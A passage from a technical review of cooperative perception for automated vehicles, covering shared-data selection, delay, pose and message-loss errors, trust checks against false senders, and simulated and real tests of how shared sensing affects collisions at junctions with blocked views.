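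Part of the reason may be that RiSe sends less data than Where2comm. RiSe's risk formula may also favour cars. Half of the score rises exponentially with closing speed, so an oncoming car can far outrank a pedestrian at the same distance. The other half depends on how close two road users will come over the next few moments, but later moments count for much less. If the time steps are half a second apart, as in the paper's motion predictions, 87% of the weight falls within the first second. An encounter 2.5 seconds away gets about 1%, although that is when a warning would be most useful.

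SRA-CP's value formula has a similar weakness because it multiplies everything by the risk score. A cell with a risk score of zero has no value, even if it is hidden and contains a child. Under the looser Union rule, the partner may still select her cell by its spatial score.

The ego vehicle can't tell from the reply why a cell wasn't sent. The cell may be empty, the partner may be unable to see it, or the selector may have rated it unimportant. The partner's coverage map rules out only the second possibility. Unless the partner reports that it checked the area and found nobody, the ego vehicle has to treat the area as unknown and plan for someone to be there.

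Repeating a request may not help if both vehicles use the same risk model. A model that underestimates the danger of slow pedestrians could keep the ego vehicle from requesting data about a crosswalk and keep its partner from sending that data unprompted.

*INTACT* (2026) reduces this dependence by having the ego vehicle make two kinds of request. The first covers places where it already suspects an object. The second covers fixed points spread across the whole grid, including hidden and distant areas where it has detected nothing, so the vehicle can request information about a place without first judging it dangerous.

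This idea is slow to apply when the bandwidth budget is small. Suppose SRA-CP reserves two of the nine cells in each message for checking a hidden stretch of lane 40 metres long and 3.2 metres wide. The stretch contains 50 cells, so checking them all takes 25 messages, or 2.5 seconds at ten messages a second. A car at 15 m/s travels 37.5 metres in that time.

A safeguard that needs less bandwidth is to attach a list of every road user the partner has detected, whatever their risk scores. This prevents the selector from discarding a child the partner's detector has found, although the list can't include a child the detector has missed. At 13 bytes per object, a list of 20 takes 260 bytes. In the 5 KB example, the nine selected cells leave 316 bytes unused, so the list would fit without displacing any of them.

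## When shared data are late, misplaced, incomplete or false

Even a complete list of everyone a partner has detected can be wrong by the time the ego vehicle uses it. The road users have moved since the partner measured them, the partner's estimate of its own position may be slightly off, and part of the message may never arrive. The partner may also have missed someone, or a faulty or malicious device may have reported someone who isn't there. Some of these errors only delay a car waiting to turn left past a truck, but others could send it into the path of an oncoming car.

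### Late data

Suppose a connected car in the side road measures an oncoming car 75 metres from the crossing point, travelling at 15 m/s. The oncoming car would arrive in 5 seconds, which is just enough time for the ego vehicle to make a 5-second turn. But if the ego vehicle uses that measurement 300 milliseconds later, the oncoming car is already 4.5 metres closer and will arrive in 4.7 seconds, before the turn is complete.

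If the message includes a time stamp and a speed, the ego vehicle can correct for the delay by moving the oncoming car forward 4.5 metres. The correction is wrong if a road user changes speed or direction after the measurement. A pedestrian who was standing still when the partner measured them, and then ran at 3 m/s, is 90 centimetres from the predicted position. The vehicles' clocks also have to agree. Wu and colleagues report timing errors of 30 to 50 milliseconds between participants in three earlier real-world datasets. At 15 m/s, that is a position error of 45 to 75 centimetres, which the ego vehicle can't detect from the time stamps.

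Radio transmission often adds little to the delay. Hawlader, Robinet and Frank (2024), in *Cooperative Perception Using V2X Communications*, drove a car around Luxembourg City while it broadcast lists of objects from its camera to a fixed receiver. Messages took 1.5 to 6 milliseconds to arrive from up to 400 metres away, and detection took another 29 milliseconds. When the car instead streamed lossless video to a cloud server with a more accurate detector, the total rose to about 450 milliseconds. Moderate compression cut this to about 40 milliseconds without lowering accuracy, but with the heaviest compression the detector missed all seven pedestrians in a sample image.

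*CooperDrive* (2026) and *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) both report total delays under a tenth of a second. Vehicles share object lists in the first system and a small selection of neural features in the second. The table shows how far an oncoming car travels during each delay.

| What the delay covers | Delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image to received object list (Hawlader and colleagues) | 36 ms | 0.5 m |
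| Lidar sweep to detection from merged features (*Assemble the Puzzle*) | 45 ms | 0.7 m |
| Object sharing, including planning (*CooperDrive*) | 89 ms | 1.3 m |
| Lossless video through a cloud server (Hawlader and colleagues) | about 450 ms | 6.8 m |
| Smallest feature messages from three senders over 4G radios (Wu and colleagues) | 893 ms | 13.4 m |

The 36-millisecond figure is optimistic because it leaves out the time needed to work out each object's position. The messages gave the sending car's position instead.

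Adding senders can lengthen delays. V2VNet, the method with the largest messages in Wu and colleagues' tests, had an AP50 of 0.33 with data from a roadside unit alone. When two cars also sent data, the delay grew from 64 to 107 seconds and AP50 fell to 0.23.

### Misplaced data

To place a reported car on its grid, the ego vehicle relies on the sender's estimate of its own pose (position and heading). A 1° heading error shifts an object 60 metres from the sender sideways by 60 × sin 1° = 1.05 metres. An oncoming car 2 metres wide, in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, then appears to straddle the lane marking. If the sender's position is also off by 1 metre in the same direction, the centre of the car falls in the next lane. If that lane is only for turning traffic, the ego vehicle may wrongly conclude that the car won't cross its path.

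Zhao and colleagues added random errors to vehicles' positions in simulated drives. As the typical error grew to 1 metre, average precision (AP) fell from 91 to 82. Realigning each vehicle's features with those of a roadside unit recovered only about 1 point. The simulator gave the roadside unit a perfectly accurate position, so the network may already have been using the unit as a reference. Real roadside units have calibration errors, so Zhao and colleagues treat robustness results from such simulations as upper bounds.

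*Assemble the Puzzle* corrects poses by aligning maps that the vehicles already exchange. On real recordings, its AP50 held at 65.7 with added pose errors of up to 1 metre and 1°, compared with 61.4 for an earlier correction method. But aligning the maps requires both vehicles to see some of the same things, and at a junction where a truck blocks the view, they may both see little more than the truck.

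### Lost messages and mismatched networks

In the Luxembourg tests, 7% of 4,000 messages never arrived. If losses were independent, a receiver would miss three particular messages in a row only about once in 2,900 times. But a building or a passing bus can block several in a row, and the average loss rate doesn't show how often this happens. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) measures how often such losses create a "wireless blind spot", in which two vehicles within 100 metres of each other exchange no messages successfully for a set period.

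Large messages are more likely to arrive incomplete because they are split across more packets. At a 7% loss rate, an object list that fits in one packet arrives 93% of the time. A 20 KB set of features fills ten packets of 2,100 bytes, and all ten arrive only 48% of the time. *LR-V2X* (2026) proposes reconstructing the missing features, and in *Assemble the Puzzle*, AP50 fell by only 0.6 points when 30% of the feature packets were lost. But reconstruction can't recover a child who appeared only in a lost packet. Most cooperative driving methods still assume perfect delivery, according to *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (2025).

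Data that arrive intact can also be hard to use when vehicles carry different sensors. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, simulated groups in which some vehicles had lidar and others only cameras. Average precision (AP) fell from 0.92 in all-lidar groups to 0.70 in mixed groups for one feature-sharing method, from 0.96 to 0.89 for another, and from 0.96 to 0.87 when vehicles shared object lists. All-camera groups did worse than mixed groups, so weaker sensors probably explain part of the loss.

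Fleets with different detectors can still share object lists, as in *CooperDrive*, but one detector's 80% confidence may mean the same as another's 60%. The solution in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) is to recalibrate a network's uncertainty estimates before using its detections.

### From bad data to collisions

Guo and colleagues also connected four sharing methods to driving software and ran it in a simulator with roadside units along the route. They then delayed the shared data by 0.5 to 1 second, or added pose errors of up to 0.6 metres in each direction and 0.6°. The table shows the percentage of routes with a collision:

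| Shared data | Normal | Late | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 26.3 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| Object lists | 26.3 | 36.8 | 31.6 |
| Features (F-Cooper) | 31.6 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| Features (V2X-ViT) | 26.3 | 42.1 | 26.3 |
| None | 36.8 | – | – |

All four methods did better than a car on its own when the shared data were accurate and timely, but three did worse than a car on its own in at least one test when the data were bad. In one run with late data, the car failed to slow for a vehicle crossing a junction and hit it. In another, a pose error put a hidden pedestrian in the wrong place, and the car braked too late. The car avoided both collisions when the data were good.

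The percentages correspond to 5 to 8 collisions on 19 routes, so the results for V2X-ViT with late data and for a car without shared data differ by only one route. The test shows that bad data can cause collisions, but it is too small to establish how often.

### What a "clear" report is worth

As with clues from other drivers' behaviour, wrongly reporting an area as clear is more dangerous than raising a false alarm, so a "clear" report needs much stronger evidence than a warning does.

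Suppose the ego vehicle puts the chance of a car in the hidden lane at 10%. A partner can see the whole lane, misses 5% of cars and reports a car in 2% of empty lanes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a car is there despite a "clear" report is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 0.005 / 0.887 = 0.6%

If the partner saw only 80% of the lane, a hidden car has a 20% chance of being in the part it didn't see. The chance of a "clear" report when a car is present rises from 0.05 to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.236. The same formula then gives a 2.6% chance of a hidden car, more than four times the chance when the partner saw the whole lane.

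The result also depends on how busy the road is:

| Chance of a hidden car before the report | After "clear", whole lane seen | After "clear", 80% seen | After "car", whole lane seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 84% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 19% | 98% |

On the quietest road, about two in three reports of a hidden car are false alarms, which would make for many unnecessary waits.

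A better detector does little to make up for a partial view. In the 10% example, a partner that never missed a car in the part it could see would still leave a 2.2% chance of a hidden car. The ego vehicle therefore has to know exactly which area its partner checked, but in the European message, the field for reporting gaps in a sensor's coverage is optional.

Repeated reports from the same vehicle help less than they appear to, because their errors can share a cause. If a hedge hides half of the oncoming car from the partner's lidar, the detector may miss the car ten times in a second. A vehicle with a different angle provides a more independent check. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses covariance intersection to merge a neighbour's tracks with the ego vehicle's own. This method accounts for possible shared errors and so avoids overstating confidence.

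Even a 0.6% chance of a hidden car is a large risk for a routine turn. The earlier approach-speed example counted a collision at 8 m/s as 64 million seconds of delay. On that scale, if 1 in 100 hidden cars led to such a collision, turning would be as bad as waiting about an hour. Reducing the chance of a hidden car to one in a million would require a partner that sees the whole lane and misses no more than about 9 cars in a million.

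### Carrying the uncertainty into the plan

Set-based sharing puts limits on where a road user could be, instead of estimating a probability. *Situational awareness using set-based estimation and vehicular communication* (Narri, Alanwar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a truck approaching a pedestrian crossing. A parked vehicle hides a pedestrian from the truck, but a roadside unit and another connected vehicle can see the pedestrian. Each sends an area that should contain the pedestrian even with the largest expected sensor error.

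For each sender, the truck's software keeps a running estimate of the area where the pedestrian could be. It expands the previous area to cover every movement the pedestrian could have made, then keeps only the part that overlaps the new measurement. If no measurement arrives, it keeps the whole expanded area. The software then takes the overlap of all the senders' areas, and the truck must avoid anywhere the pedestrian could go from there.

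If the roadside unit places the pedestrian between 10 and 12 metres along the kerb, the connected vehicle places them between 11 and 13, and both ranges are right, the pedestrian must be between 11 and 12. But if the roadside unit's error is larger than its range allows for and the pedestrian is really at 12.5 metres, the overlap leaves out their true position. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one is wrong, but Narri and colleagues leave that case to future work.

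They tested the method on Scania's test track with the company's autonomous vehicles. Processing the sensor data took about 200 milliseconds, during which a pedestrian at 2 m/s moves 40 centimetres, so they enlarged each area to allow for that movement. The radio added about 20 milliseconds, which they ignored because the pedestrian would move only about 4 centimetres. Ignoring the radio delay would be less safe for an oncoming car, which covers 30 centimetres in that time at 15 m/s. Data from two senders narrowed down the pedestrian's position more than data from one.

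The track tests measured how well the system located the pedestrian. Narri and colleagues compared the effects on driving in simulation:

| | Pedestrian behind the parked vehicle | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| No shared data | Truck stops | Truck stops |
| Shared data | Truck stops about 5 metres from the pedestrian | Truck continues at its normal speed |

The truck continues when neither sender reports a pedestrian, but this can happen either because nobody is there or because both senders failed to detect someone. The paper assumes that there are no false detections and leaves sensor and radio outages to future work. Its guarantee covers the position of a detected pedestrian, but not whether an area with no reported pedestrians is empty.

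In *Share the Unseen*, Nyberg and colleagues have vehicles report empty space with a time stamp. The receiver assumes that hidden traffic has been moving into that space since the time stamp. Suppose a roadside unit reports 60 metres of empty lane, and a hidden car could be travelling at 18 m/s. After 300 milliseconds, only 54.6 metres are certain to be empty. The left turn from the edge of the lane, discussed earlier, needs 51 metres, so the report stays usable for half a second. A message that arrives late and out of order may still rule out some hidden traffic, but a lost one leaves the receiver with a larger area to treat as possibly occupied.

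In the simulated left turn described earlier, sharing without memory did not help because the passing car hid the same lane from both the ego vehicle and the roadside sensor.

Nyberg and colleagues then tested sharing and memory together, with three trucks on the Scania track. A tractor with a semitrailer had to turn right at a T-junction, and its wide turn would briefly take it into the opposite lane. A parked tractor acted as the roadside unit. A construction truck drove past and hid part of the opposite lane from both tractors. The software correctly kept marking the lane behind the construction truck as empty, even after several messages were lost. At the far end of the lane, where it had processed no recent report, it assumed that a vehicle might have entered.

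The parked tractor used the free-space container from the early European draft, but its description of the empty space was too large for one message, so it split the description between two. The method assumes that any area reported as free really is free. Nyberg and colleagues suggest a safety margin for sensor noise, but they warn that heading errors from moving senders could be large. At 60 metres, a 1° heading error would mark as empty a strip about a metre wide that the sender might never have seen.

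### Signatures and second witnesses

A digital signature shows that a message came from a device with a valid certificate and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its content is true. A certified car can send wrong positions with valid signatures if its lidar is misaligned or an attacker controls it.

Receivers can therefore also check whether a reported movement is physically possible, whether it matches what their own sensors detect, and whether other senders report the same movement. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes a method called ROBOSAC, which merges data from random groups of senders and compares each result with what the ego vehicle detects on its own.

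Comparing shared reports with the ego vehicle's own detections can expose a car reported on ground that the ego vehicle can see is empty. Reports of hidden cars are harder to check, because even honest ones disagree with those detections. A strict filter may therefore reject the most useful information. When Zhao and colleagues applied trust filters with no attacker present, average precision (AP) fell by 21 points if the filter compared senders with the ego vehicle and by 13 if it used a roadside unit instead. Corrupting one sender's data without any filter lowered AP by only 0.7 points. But that corruption was random noise, not a deliberate attempt to fool the detector, and the simulated scenes had many overlapping views to outweigh it.

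A dishonest sender can also hide one false report among many true ones. If it reports 99 parked cars correctly and leaves out the oncoming one, its average accuracy is 99%. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) checks reports against other vehicles' observations. It keeps a separate trust score for selected pairs of sender and object, and the lowest score limits overall trust in that sender. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) trusts no sender in advance, and notes that attackers can also interfere with the ego vehicle's own lidar.

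These comparisons offer little help when only one connected vehicle can see the hidden lane. Suppose five vehicles can see it and each has a 6% chance of being connected, in line with the corridor measurement that Zhao and colleagues cite. There is a 27% chance that at least one is connected, but only a 3% chance that two or more are. With only one report, the ego vehicle can still check whether it is physically possible and whether the sender's earlier reports matched what later came into view, but neither check proves that the lane is clear now.

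### Adding caution or granting permission

One policy is to let shared data add hidden road users to the ego vehicle's map but never remove them. A false "clear" report then changes nothing. A false report of a car delays the ego vehicle, and could cause a rear-end collision if the vehicle brakes hard, but it can't send the vehicle across oncoming traffic.

How much this caution-only policy helps depends on the planner. If the hatchback's planner ignores hidden people, a warning about the child behind the food truck could prevent a collision. A worst-case planner already assumes that someone may be there, so the warning adds little unless the child is moving faster than the planner allows for. Such a planner gains mainly from shared data that permit it to proceed, as in Narri and colleagues' simulation, so a caution-only policy would leave the car behind the truck waiting to turn left.

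In *Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication*, Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017) use a more permissive policy. A vehicle's own sensors handle all basic driving, but radio data override them whenever possible so that vehicles can cross junctions more efficiently. In their numerical tests, a burst of radio failures increased crossing delays only slightly.

Permission to rely on shared data matters most at the edge of the oncoming lane, the last place where the ego vehicle can change its plan. A sensible compromise would let the vehicle enter the lane based on shared data only if the data explicitly mark the lane as empty and cover every stretch from which a car could arrive in time to collide with it. The vehicle would also have to shrink the area reported as empty to allow for delay and pose errors.

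Data from a roadside unit are a better basis for letting a vehicle proceed than data from a passing car, because engineers can survey the unit's position and measure over months of traffic how often it misses vehicles. Data from a lone car with an unknown miss rate should only be able to make the receiving vehicle more cautious.

### If the link fails halfway through the turn

If the link fails before the ego vehicle enters the oncoming lane, the vehicle can stop at the edge of that lane and rely on its own sensors again. Once it is in the lane, stopping is usually the wrong response.

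In the earlier example, the ego vehicle starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and travels 8 metres to clear the lane, which takes 2.8 seconds. Halfway across, it is moving at 4 m/s and needs another 0.8 seconds to clear the lane. Braking at 5 m/s² would also take 0.8 seconds and leave it stopped across the lane. It should finish the turn unless its own sensors detect a conflict ahead.

That is safe only if the ego vehicle had enough information before it set off. If the latest report is 300 milliseconds old and the turn takes 2.8 seconds, a hidden car travelling at 18 m/s could cover about 56 metres between the report and the end of the turn, so the report must show at least that much empty lane. A turn that meets this condition doesn't depend on any later message. If the ego vehicle sets off with only 40 metres confirmed empty and relies on updates for the rest, a broken link can leave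 it in the lane with no safe choice. The ego vehicle must also check that its exit is clear, because a pedestrian on the far crosswalk could force it to stop in the lane after the report has expired.

An automated vehicle in trouble normally falls back on a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe state, for example by slowing to a stop. Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues warn that disruption and risk increase when several vehicles do this in the same area at about the same time (*Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, 2021). A failed roadside unit could trigger the manoeuvre in several nearby vehicles at about the same time.

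*A Roadside Unit for Infrastructure Assisted Intersection Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) leaves to future work a fallback that needs neither human help nor full stops. In *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2017), Savic and colleagues had already designed a method for crossing junctions that tolerates an unknown number of communication failures. According to their analysis, the method keeps vehicles safe and still lets them through in all realistic situations.

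A lost link is harder to handle if the oncoming vehicle has agreed by radio to give way. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) describes a lane-change protocol whose time limit is the expected duration of the manoeuvre plus 3 seconds. A similar rule for the left turn could require the oncoming vehicle to keep giving way for 5.8 seconds, even if it received no further messages. But the agreement wouldn't bind an older car without a radio in the next lane, and the vehicle giving way might block the turning vehicle's view of that car.

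## How much shared sensing reduces danger and how many vehicles must take part

Shared data make a road safer only if they change how someone drives. A detector can gain several points of average precision (AP) by finding cars that stay parked, and an automated car can turn in front of an oncoming vehicle even after its system has detected it. Researchers therefore also test whole driving systems, mostly in simulators where the car's own braking and steering change what happens next. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts this "closed-loop" testing with the more common method of comparing a predicted path with a recorded one, which can't show whether a roadside warning made a car brake in time.

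Detection scores can be much lower in a driving simulator than on recordings. Guo and colleagues connected four sharing methods to driving software. Three of them had an average precision (AP) of 0.96 on a standard set of simulated recordings, but when the same methods supplied data to a moving car in a simulator, AP averaged between 0.44 and 0.61. The scenes were different, which may explain part of the drop. Even with good data, sharing reduced the number of routes with a crash by only one or two.

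Detection mattered in those tests, since AP was about 15% lower on runs that ended in a collision or another driving violation. But when shared data arrived on time and was correctly positioned, only one of the six types of detection error had a statistically significant link with violations. In that type of error, the ego vehicle had missed or misjudged an object, and the object's estimated position was still slightly off after the shared data was added.

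### Staged encounters behind a truck

*AutoCast* (2021) used the CARLA driving simulator to test three encounters from the US regulator's list of common pre-crash situations. In each one, a truck hides a car that has no radio and is about to cross the ego vehicle's path. Vehicles that can see the hidden car send their laser points for it over a simulated radio channel with a peak rate of 7.2 Mbit/s.

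Each encounter had 24 variations. The hidden car travelled at 20 to 40 km/h, and its arrival was timed so that the two cars would nearly collide if neither driver reacted. A near miss meant passing within 2 metres. The table shows the results in light traffic:

| Encounter | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a stopped truck | About 5% crashes, 20% near misses | No crashes, about 5% near misses |
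| Unprotected left turn | 16.7% crashes, 16.7% near misses | All safe |
| Another driver runs a red light | 75% crashes, 25% near misses | No crashes, a few near misses |

Without shared sensing, the overtaking car rarely crashed, but in more than half of the runs it met the hidden car head-on and both stopped, unable to move forward. On crowded roads, it mattered which data the vehicles shared. With ten or more vehicles nearby, a version that sent data about objects in turn, without ranking them, had bad outcomes in about half of its runs. With AutoCast's ranking, there were only a few near misses, even with 40 vehicles.

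These crash rates don't apply to ordinary driving, because every encounter was set up to be nearly a collision. The comparison car also planned only around objects it had detected. A planner that assumed the worst about unseen areas would have waited or crept forward, and would probably have crashed less often but taken longer. The results show that shared data can help an incautious planner avoid crashes, but not how much the data would help a cautious one.

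*COOPERNAUT* (2022) trained a neural network to drive directly from the lidar data of several connected vehicles, using a simulator built around the same kind of encounter. The network learned by imitating a hand-written expert program and drove more reliably in risky traffic than networks without shared data. The paper left open when vehicles should communicate and what they should send.

### What a roadside view added in simulation

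*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,158 causes of braking in the training data of a widely used cooperative driving simulator. The car's own sensors could detect 97.7% of them, and none was a road user ahead that only the roadside unit could see. A network trained to imitate these drives therefore has almost no examples of shared data changing what a driver should do.

The method leaves the planner unchanged, which uses only the car's own sensors and proposes many combinations of path and speed. A second network predicts the movements of everyone detected by the car, a roadside unit or another vehicle. If the planner's first choice has a predicted collision risk above 30%, the software switches to the closest acceptable alternative. The limit is less loose than it sounds because it applies to a 4-second forecast that the software renews every 0.2 seconds.

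The tests covered 85 simulated routes and used a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. The planner alone scored 57.6 out of 100. Checking its choices against the car's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding the roadside unit's detections raised it to 70.7. The second gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 15.5 points. Shared data also reduced the number of routes on which the car got stuck or ran out of time from 28 to 18.

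TCP, a planner that uses no shared data, scored 66.7, more than any of the five older cooperative methods in the comparison. It also hit fewer pedestrians per kilometre than the new method, but it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 routes, and a car can have a low collision rate simply because it often stands still.

In 303 episodes, the planner's choice was too risky because of someone whom only the roadside unit had reported. The car's own sensors confirmed the conflict in 73% of these episodes, typically 1.4 seconds after the roadside warning. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in that time.

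Li and colleagues also staged 72 short encounters in which they erased every pedestrian from the car's camera images and lidar points. The car collided in 51 of them without roadside data and in 19 with it. This is closer to a test of failed sensors than of occlusion, because the car couldn't detect pedestrians in plain view either. With its sensors working and roadside data available, it still collided in 17. Most of its collisions with people stepping out happened when the person entered the lane about a second after becoming visible, which left too little time for the car to stop fully.

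In another set of simulated scenes with several connected vehicles, messages between them cut the number of vehicles involved in collisions from 21 to 8 out of 175. Those messages also included each vehicle's planned path and an agreed order of priority, so the reduction can't be attributed to better sensing alone. All of these tests assumed perfect communication.

A vehicle that blocks the view can also relay a warning. In *LAST-V2X* (2026), the first of three simulated vehicles braked hard, out of sight and radio range of the third. When the middle vehicle relayed the warning, the third braked 1.5 seconds after the first and did not hit the vehicle ahead in any of 10 runs. Without the relay, the third vehicle waited 3.5 seconds for visual evidence and crashed in 7 runs. It crashed in 9 when the middle vehicle had no radio.

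### Tests with real cars

In *CooperDrive*, Toyota researchers drove two minivans through real junctions with blocked views. One minivan sent its position and a list of detected objects to the other, whose planning software was unchanged. During a left turn without shared data, the turning minivan detected a crossing car only as that car entered the area where their paths met. With shared data, it received information about the car from the start and planned an early stop.

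| Measure | Own sensors only | With shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time to collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Distance from the conflict area | 2.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety rule | 18% | 2% |
| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 0.31 m/s² | 0.06 m/s² |

The object lists used 0.09 Mbit/s, compared with over 660 Mbit/s for the feature-sharing methods the researchers had considered. The results are good evidence that a modest radio link can change a real car's plan. They are weaker evidence about crashes, since none occurred, and the paper doesn't report how many runs it averaged or how much they varied. Braking was also very gentle even without sharing, which suggests that most of the driving was far from an emergency.

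A US government-funded project, reported in *Development of a Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Taherpour and colleagues, 2025), staged a collision with a dummy pedestrian. The dummy was on a moving platform behind large boxes, next to a marked crosswalk on a test road. A camera on a pole had a view over the boxes, and a computer at the base of the pole sent the dummy's position to an approaching automated car. The car stopped safely when the dummy was in plain view. When the dummy came out from behind the boxes, the car stopped if the roadside system was on and hit the dummy if it was off.

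The project demonstrated each case only once, so the results don't give a collision rate. Its report describes the car's approach only as being at "controlled speeds". Without the actual speed, nobody can check whether a car that slowed down for the boxes, as Koopman would want, could have stopped without help.

### Adding up danger over time

Staged tests can't show how often hidden road users are dangerous in ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues estimate this from recordings of real roads. Their measure, Risk of Tracking Loss (RTL), starts with a risk weight P for every pair of road users at each moment. P is zero if there is a clear view between them. Otherwise,

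P = min(1, max(0, kΔv/d²))

where Δv is their relative speed and d is the distance between them. The minimum and maximum keep P between 0 and 1. The coefficient k depends on the type of encounter. It is highest if the areas the two could occupy over the next 0.6 seconds overlap, especially when one is approaching from the side, and low if either is stationary.

If k is 3, the highest baseline value in the paper, and a hidden car is closing at 25 m/s, P is 0.19 at 20 metres and 0.75 at 10 metres.

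The software then adds up P over each unbroken period while the view stays blocked. A road user's RTL is the largest total it reaches with any one other road user in a single period. RTL is expressed as time, so an RTL of 100 milliseconds is equivalent to 100 milliseconds at the maximum risk of 1. The paper counts anything below 50 milliseconds as low and anything above 200 as high.

Adding up risk over time has an odd effect. If a hidden car approaches in a straight line from distance d₁ to d₂, and P stays below 1, the total is

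k(1/d₂ − 1/d₁)

With k at 3, a car that stays hidden from 20 metres to 10 metres adds 150 milliseconds to RTL, whether it closes at 25 or 30 m/s. A faster car has a higher P but is hidden for less time, and the two effects cancel out. Speed can still affect the result by changing k. A car that stays in a blind spot for 30 seconds with P at 0.005 also adds 150 milliseconds. The researchers see this as a strength because RTL captures long, mild risks, but a driver with half a minute to notice the other car is surely in less danger.

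They found that RTL was generally higher where traffic was heavier, and that it picked out plausible near misses, such as conflicts during unprotected left turns. They didn't compare it with crash records. The absolute values depend heavily on the chosen settings, so comparisons made with the same settings are more informative than the values themselves. In one test, widening the safety margin around each vehicle from 0.3 to 0.5 metres raised the starting risk from 124 to 253 milliseconds.

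### Two datasets and a late benefit

The first dataset, SIND, contains drone recordings of junctions in four Chinese cities, 20 minutes from each. The second consists of 20-second scenes from Waymo's driving data, including a T-junction and a merging lane. For every moment, the software worked out who could see whom within 75 metres, treating other vehicles and everything beyond the road's edge as opaque.

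It then gave radios to a random share of vehicles, known as the penetration rate. Connected vehicles shared everything they saw over a range of 200 metres and could forward one another's messages, with no delay or loss. In this test, all vehicles had a 360° view. The table shows the average RTL of the worst-affected tenth, as a share of its value without any sharing:

| Encounter | 25% equipped | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
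|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changchun, between vehicles | 92% | 82% | 64% | 42% | 1% |
| Tianjin, between vehicles | 85% | 65% | 37% | 22% | 0% |
| Tianjin, vehicles with pedestrians and riders | 91% | 75% | 46% | 20% | 0% |
| Merging lane, between vehicles | 88% | 72% | 51% | 34% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a substantial benefit requires 75% to 90% of vehicles to take part. A simple formula explains why the benefit starts slowly. The ego vehicle learns about a hidden road user only if it has a radio and at least one vehicle with a view of that road user has one too. If a share p of vehicles is equipped at random and n of them have a view, the chance of this is

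p(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

When p is small, this is roughly np², so doubling the penetration rate makes sharing about four times as likely to help. Once most hidden road users have at least one equipped viewer, the main limit is whether the ego vehicle can receive the data.

With six viewers, the formula gives 90% coverage at 90% penetration, which would leave 10% of the risk. In Changchun, however, 42% of the worst-decile risk remained. Part of this gap may come from measuring only the worst-affected tenth of vehicles. At 90% penetration, a tenth of vehicles have no radio and keep all of their original risk. If sharing removed the risk for every other vehicle, those without radios would make up the entire worst-affected tenth. Their average risk would equal the average for all vehicles before sharing, which could well be 42% of the original worst-decile figure.

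If so, the average risk across all vehicles in Changchun had already fallen by about 90%. The sudden drop to 1% at full penetration would then reflect the last unequipped vehicles getting radios, rather than the network reaching a threshold. The paper's figures don't settle this, but they also don't show that equipped vehicles benefit little at 75% penetration.

### Vehicles that only receive

Since the ego vehicle's own radio is the main limit, Wang and colleagues propose letting every vehicle receive warnings, including those that can't send any. A robotaxi could then warn the driver of an ordinary car about a hidden pedestrian. This reduces the formula to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares both formulas for n = 6. Its first row uses the 6% share of connected vehicles that researchers measured on one large road corridor.

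| Vehicles that share data | Covered if only they can receive | Covered if every vehicle can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 31% |
| 25% | 21% | 82% |
| 50% | 49% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99% |

The simulation gave similar results for vehicle pairs in Tianjin. The average RTL of the worst-affected tenth started at 124 milliseconds. It fell to 18 milliseconds with receive-only vehicles when 25% of vehicles shared data, but was still 43 milliseconds with two-way sharing when 75% took part. Sharing by 25% of vehicles with receive-only vehicles also outperformed two-way sharing at 75% in all nine variations of the risk settings.

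The formula predicts this ranking, but several assumptions make the benefit look larger than it would be on a real road. The most important is that, in this part of the study, connected vehicles had a 360° view while all others had only a 120° view to the front, with no allowance for mirrors or head turns. Some of the "hidden" road users were therefore just behind or beside a driver, with nothing blocking the view, and a warning about a car the driver could see in a mirror counted as a benefit. When every vehicle had a 360° view, most RTL values were below 50 milliseconds, compared with up to 700 with the narrow view.

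Because the connected vehicles have a wider view, adding more of them improves sensing as well as communication. The fall in risk from zero penetration therefore can't all be due to shared data. The wider view doesn't explain why receive-only sharing at 25% did better than two-way sharing at 75%, since it should have favoured the two-way system.

The "non-connected" vehicles also need equipment. Each one must have a radio receiver, locate itself accurately enough to place the hidden road user, and have a way to warn the driver. A penetration rate of 25% in this study therefore means that a quarter of vehicles share data and all the rest can receive it. If only half of all vehicles had receivers, coverage at 25% penetration would fall from 82% to 41%.

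Drivers must then respond in time. If they did so for half of the warnings they received, the 41% would fall to 21%, the same as with two-way sharing between automated vehicles at that penetration rate. The simulation treats the risk as gone as soon as the data arrive and leaves out radio delays, which matter more when a message passes through several vehicles and a driver then has to notice it.

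### Parked cars as extra viewers

*Mitigating Vulnerable Road Users Occlusion Risk Via Collective Perception* (Wolff and Xhoxhi, 2024) found a large benefit with a much smaller share of vehicles taking part. The study used drone recordings of two junctions in Aachen, Germany, to count pedestrians and cyclists who were hidden from an approaching vehicle and close enough to be at risk.

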